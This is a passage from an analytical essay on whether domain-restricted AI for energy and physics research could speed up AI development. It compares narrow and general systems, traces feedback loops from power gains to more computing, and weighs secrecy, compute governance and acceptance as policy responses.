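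Other general systems cover a similar range. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) tested Praxist, a system in which groups of AI agents try different designs and pass what they learn to the next round. It earned medals on 60 of the 75 tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering. It also designed a magnetic controller for a tokamak, which was the best of those compared at keeping the plasma going but not the most precise over the full pulse. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes agents, built on leading general models, that take instructions in ordinary language and set up, run and analyze simulations of fusion driven by lasers or similar devices. Using these agents to design real experiments would first require checking the simulations against measurements.

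### Would narrow or general systems gain more?

The measured electricity savings so far come from narrow controllers. Ostrovsky expects many of AI's future energy savings to come from traditional machine learning of this kind, and some from scientific discoveries made with language models. Narrow networks are better suited to running equipment because they can be small enough to respond within microseconds and are easier to test.

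General systems have an advantage over specialized ones in research. Google DeepMind's earlier program AlphaTensor specialized in finding faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). For four-by-four matrices, it beat the best known method only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a general system, found a method for four-by-four matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best.

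A restricted system can still be large. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) presents a large generative model trained on more than 8,000 plasma pulses from over a decade of experiments. It handles many kinds of measurement, taken at rates from a few times a second to millions. The pulses total only about 12 hours of data, so larger models of this kind may need simulations to supplement the experiments.

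Narrow systems will probably provide most of the savings at working data centers in the next few years. General systems seem more likely to produce the largest gains later, because a new power plant needs materials research, permits, contracts and construction as well as physics. But a company with a general system can gain computing power sooner by using it to improve chips and training code. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time needed no extra electricity or grid connection. Restricting an AI to energy and physics would therefore block some of the fastest ways it could speed up AI, though it could still do so through energy advances.

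### How an energy result could speed up AI

Most discussion of AI speeding up its own development concerns software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two other feedback loops. AI could design better chips, and robots could build more chip factories. Both would improve AI even if its software stayed the same, because developers could train models with more computing power and run more copies of them, including copies that do AI research.

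They don't treat electricity as a separate loop, but they include energy production in the industrial base that robots might expand. The same reasoning can apply to an AI that knows only physics:

1. The AI finds a way to free or generate more power.
2. A company uses the power to run more chips.
3. The company trains a better general AI on those chips.
4. The general AI helps with further research on energy, chips and software.

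The physics-only AI takes part only in the first step, which doesn't require it to know what a chip is. Its developers can control what it learns, but that doesn't let them control what data center owners do with its results.

The restriction doesn't block the effect, but the argument doesn't show that the effect is large. According to Davidson and colleagues, progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to research more than doubles its output. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Better cooling could never match that, because even at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, removing all overhead would add only about half a doubling, and further research would add nothing more.

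Cooling control also does little to continue the cycle, because a small network that runs fans and valves doesn't improve when AI companies get more chips. It gives AI training a one-time boost. The cycle continues only if the general AI takes over energy research, and by then it can also work on its own software, where results arrive much faster. The first three delays in the table come from Davidson and colleagues, and the rest come from the evidence on energy.

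| Improvement | Typical delay before it helps AI |
|---|---|
| Better AI software | About 3 months to train a new leading model |
| Better chip designs | Many months |
| New chip factories | Years |
| Learned cooling control | Months, plus any wait for chips |
| New power plant on the American grid | 4–6 years for the connection |
| First ARC fusion plant | Probably until the middle or late 2030s |

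Building more power plants has no limit like the one on cooling, because twice as many robots could build twice as many plants. Davidson and colleagues reason similarly about chip factories and put the chance that this loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 80%. That estimate doesn't apply to energy because it leaves out human bottlenecks such as regulation, which cause much of the delay in energy projects.

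### How slow, visible and shared the gains are

Most large energy gains need people's agreement. Regulators must approve new grid rules, local governments must issue permits, and a company must buy the chips. Each decision gives people a chance to notice the effect on AI and respond. Cooling control is an exception because an owner can install it without asking anyone outside the company.

A 6% gain from new software is also harder to see than a new power plant or a row of cooling towers. Epoch AI can identify a data center's cooling equipment in satellite images, which helps it estimate the site's power, but those estimates are far too rough to reveal a gain that small.

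Other customers would use much of any new electricity. The forecast by Smith and colleagues implies that American electricity use will grow by about 1,400 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers of all kinds will take around a third of the increase. The share of additional power matters more here than the share of total power, which Ostrovsky puts at only a few percent for AI, 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting.

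AI companies can also reserve new power for themselves. Google has invested in CFS and agreed to buy half the output of its first plant. According to Google's *Our latest bet on a fusion-powered future*, the company has contracted for more than 22 GW of clean energy since 2010. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI computing that these companies can outbid most other customers. In Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), CFS chief executive Bob Mumgaard argues that AI can help supply energy as well as add to demand. Google is helping to create the supply here and will also use much of it.

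### If robots build the power plants

These delays could shrink if AI took over physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast the American economy could grow if AI could do all human cognitive work. Binder argues that such an AI could also control robots, which could build more robots, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Using government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

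Electricity would grow more slowly at first, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder expects generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. If capacity grew at the same rate, the United States would have to add an average of about 330 GW a year during the first doubling. That is more than seven times the yearly additions in its gas boom of 2001–2005, but less than the 400 GW or more that China added in 2024. The first doubling is therefore physically plausible, though China already had the factories and workers to build at that pace.

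Electricity might become scarcer in this scenario, since robots and chip factories would multiply faster than power plants. A better reactor design or a way to carry more power on existing lines would then be worth much more to AI developers than it is now. Robots could also build a new design soon after researchers finished it. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on any new technology, so results from an energy AI could speed up growth further.

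However, all this depends on an AI that can do every kind of remote work, which Binder doesn't think is close. A physics-only AI couldn't negotiate contracts or manage building sites. By the time a general AI could do this, it could also improve chips and AI software, so the physics-only AI would account for only a small part of the acceleration. Binder's growth rates also describe how fast production could grow if nobody stopped it. Voters and regulators could delay power plants, although Binder expects permissive places to attract the construction and pull ahead.

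### Withholding energy results

Someone who worries about this route could keep certain results secret. The best argument for this is that publication is permanent. If an AI found a way for data centers to get 40% more computing from the same power, its developers could withhold the result and release it later, but they couldn't take it back once it was published. The public would lose least from secrecy about results that are useful mainly to data centers, such as a new method for cooling densely packed AI chips.

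Few of the results so far fit that description. The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested saves energy in ordinary buildings, and better grid software helps every customer. Withholding a 6% cooling gain from every data center would set AI computing back by only about two months of chip progress, and the delay would end once someone else found a similar method. Zhan and colleagues have already published theirs, and TORAX is open-source software.

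Secrecy could also favor AI developers that do their own energy research. Google develops frontier AI, owns data centers and does some of the leading research on cooling and fusion control. If it kept a result private, it could still use that result in its own data centers, while its competitors and the public could not. Withholding would therefore make sense only for an unusually large, unpublished result that mainly helps AI, and only if the developer agreed not to use it either.

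### Governing large computing sites

Governments could instead limit or supervise computing. The main advantage is that such a rule would apply whether extra computing came from better cooling, a new power plant or better chips. Energy researchers could publish freely, and regulators wouldn't have to guess which energy results might help AI. Governments can also control hardware more easily than ideas. A frontier data center takes more than a year to build and contains hundreds of thousands of scarce chips, and the most advanced chips all depend on machines from ASML.

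The limit should be on computing rather than electricity. If a site were limited to 1 GW but could replace its chips freely, efficiency gains of 28–40% a year would give it 3.4 to 5.4 times as much computing after five years. Better cooling would add a little more. If the limit were on the number of H100-equivalents, a cooling controller would lower the owner's electricity bill but would not increase the computing available for training.

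Companies could easily avoid a rule for single sites by dividing a training run among several. In Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW training run divided among 23 sites, the average site used about 430 MW. A rule that applied only to sites above 1 GW would miss all of them, so regulators would have to count the combined computing that a company uses for one run. They would also need chip records and inspections, because satellite images show roughly how much power a site can use but not what it computes.

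Flexible data centers have shown that outsiders can direct a site's power use. NVIDIA reports that in the British trial, EPRI and the utility National Grid set more than 200 power targets, and the computers met all of them. In an emergency test, the computers cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Governments could use similar controls to slow a site down, but the operator would have to cooperate, and a site with its own generators could keep running.

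Binder's point about permissive places applies here too. If one country limited its data centers, companies might build in another. Scarce chips would make this harder than moving a factory, but a strict limit would probably still need agreement among the countries that make and buy most of the chips. Even so, this response addresses the source of the worry much more directly than secrecy about energy does.

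### Accepting the effect

The third option is to publish energy results and accept that some of the power will go to AI. Most of the benefits would go to other electricity users. Americans use far more electricity for air conditioning and lighting than for AI, and American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025, more than even the high forecast for American AI in 2030. Cheaper clean power could lower bills and emissions for all these users.

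Less energy research might also lead to dirtier AI instead of less AI, if more companies turn to gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that after xAI installed turbines at its first Memphis data center, nearby neighborhoods saw a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease. About 65% of data centers' energy in 2026 came from nonrenewable sources, compared with about 57% for the American grid. If better use of the grid replaced some of these turbines, people nearby would have cleaner air, and the data center might do no more computing than before. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* says that flexible data centers could connect without major new network capacity and help lower network charges for other customers.

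Some supporters of domain-restricted AI have another reason to accept the effect. They hoped the wealth from this AI's results would pay for work on making other AI safe, though someone would have to choose to spend it that way.

It is reasonable to accept the gains that look likely by 2030, because most are worth only a few months of chip progress. The gain from flexible demand is larger, but it depends mostly on regulators and utilities, who can attach conditions to the connections they offer. Accepting further gains would be riskier if robots could build power plants quickly and electricity had become the limiting factor for AI computing power. Governments would need a way to supervise large training runs before then, because they would have much less time to create one once construction sped up.
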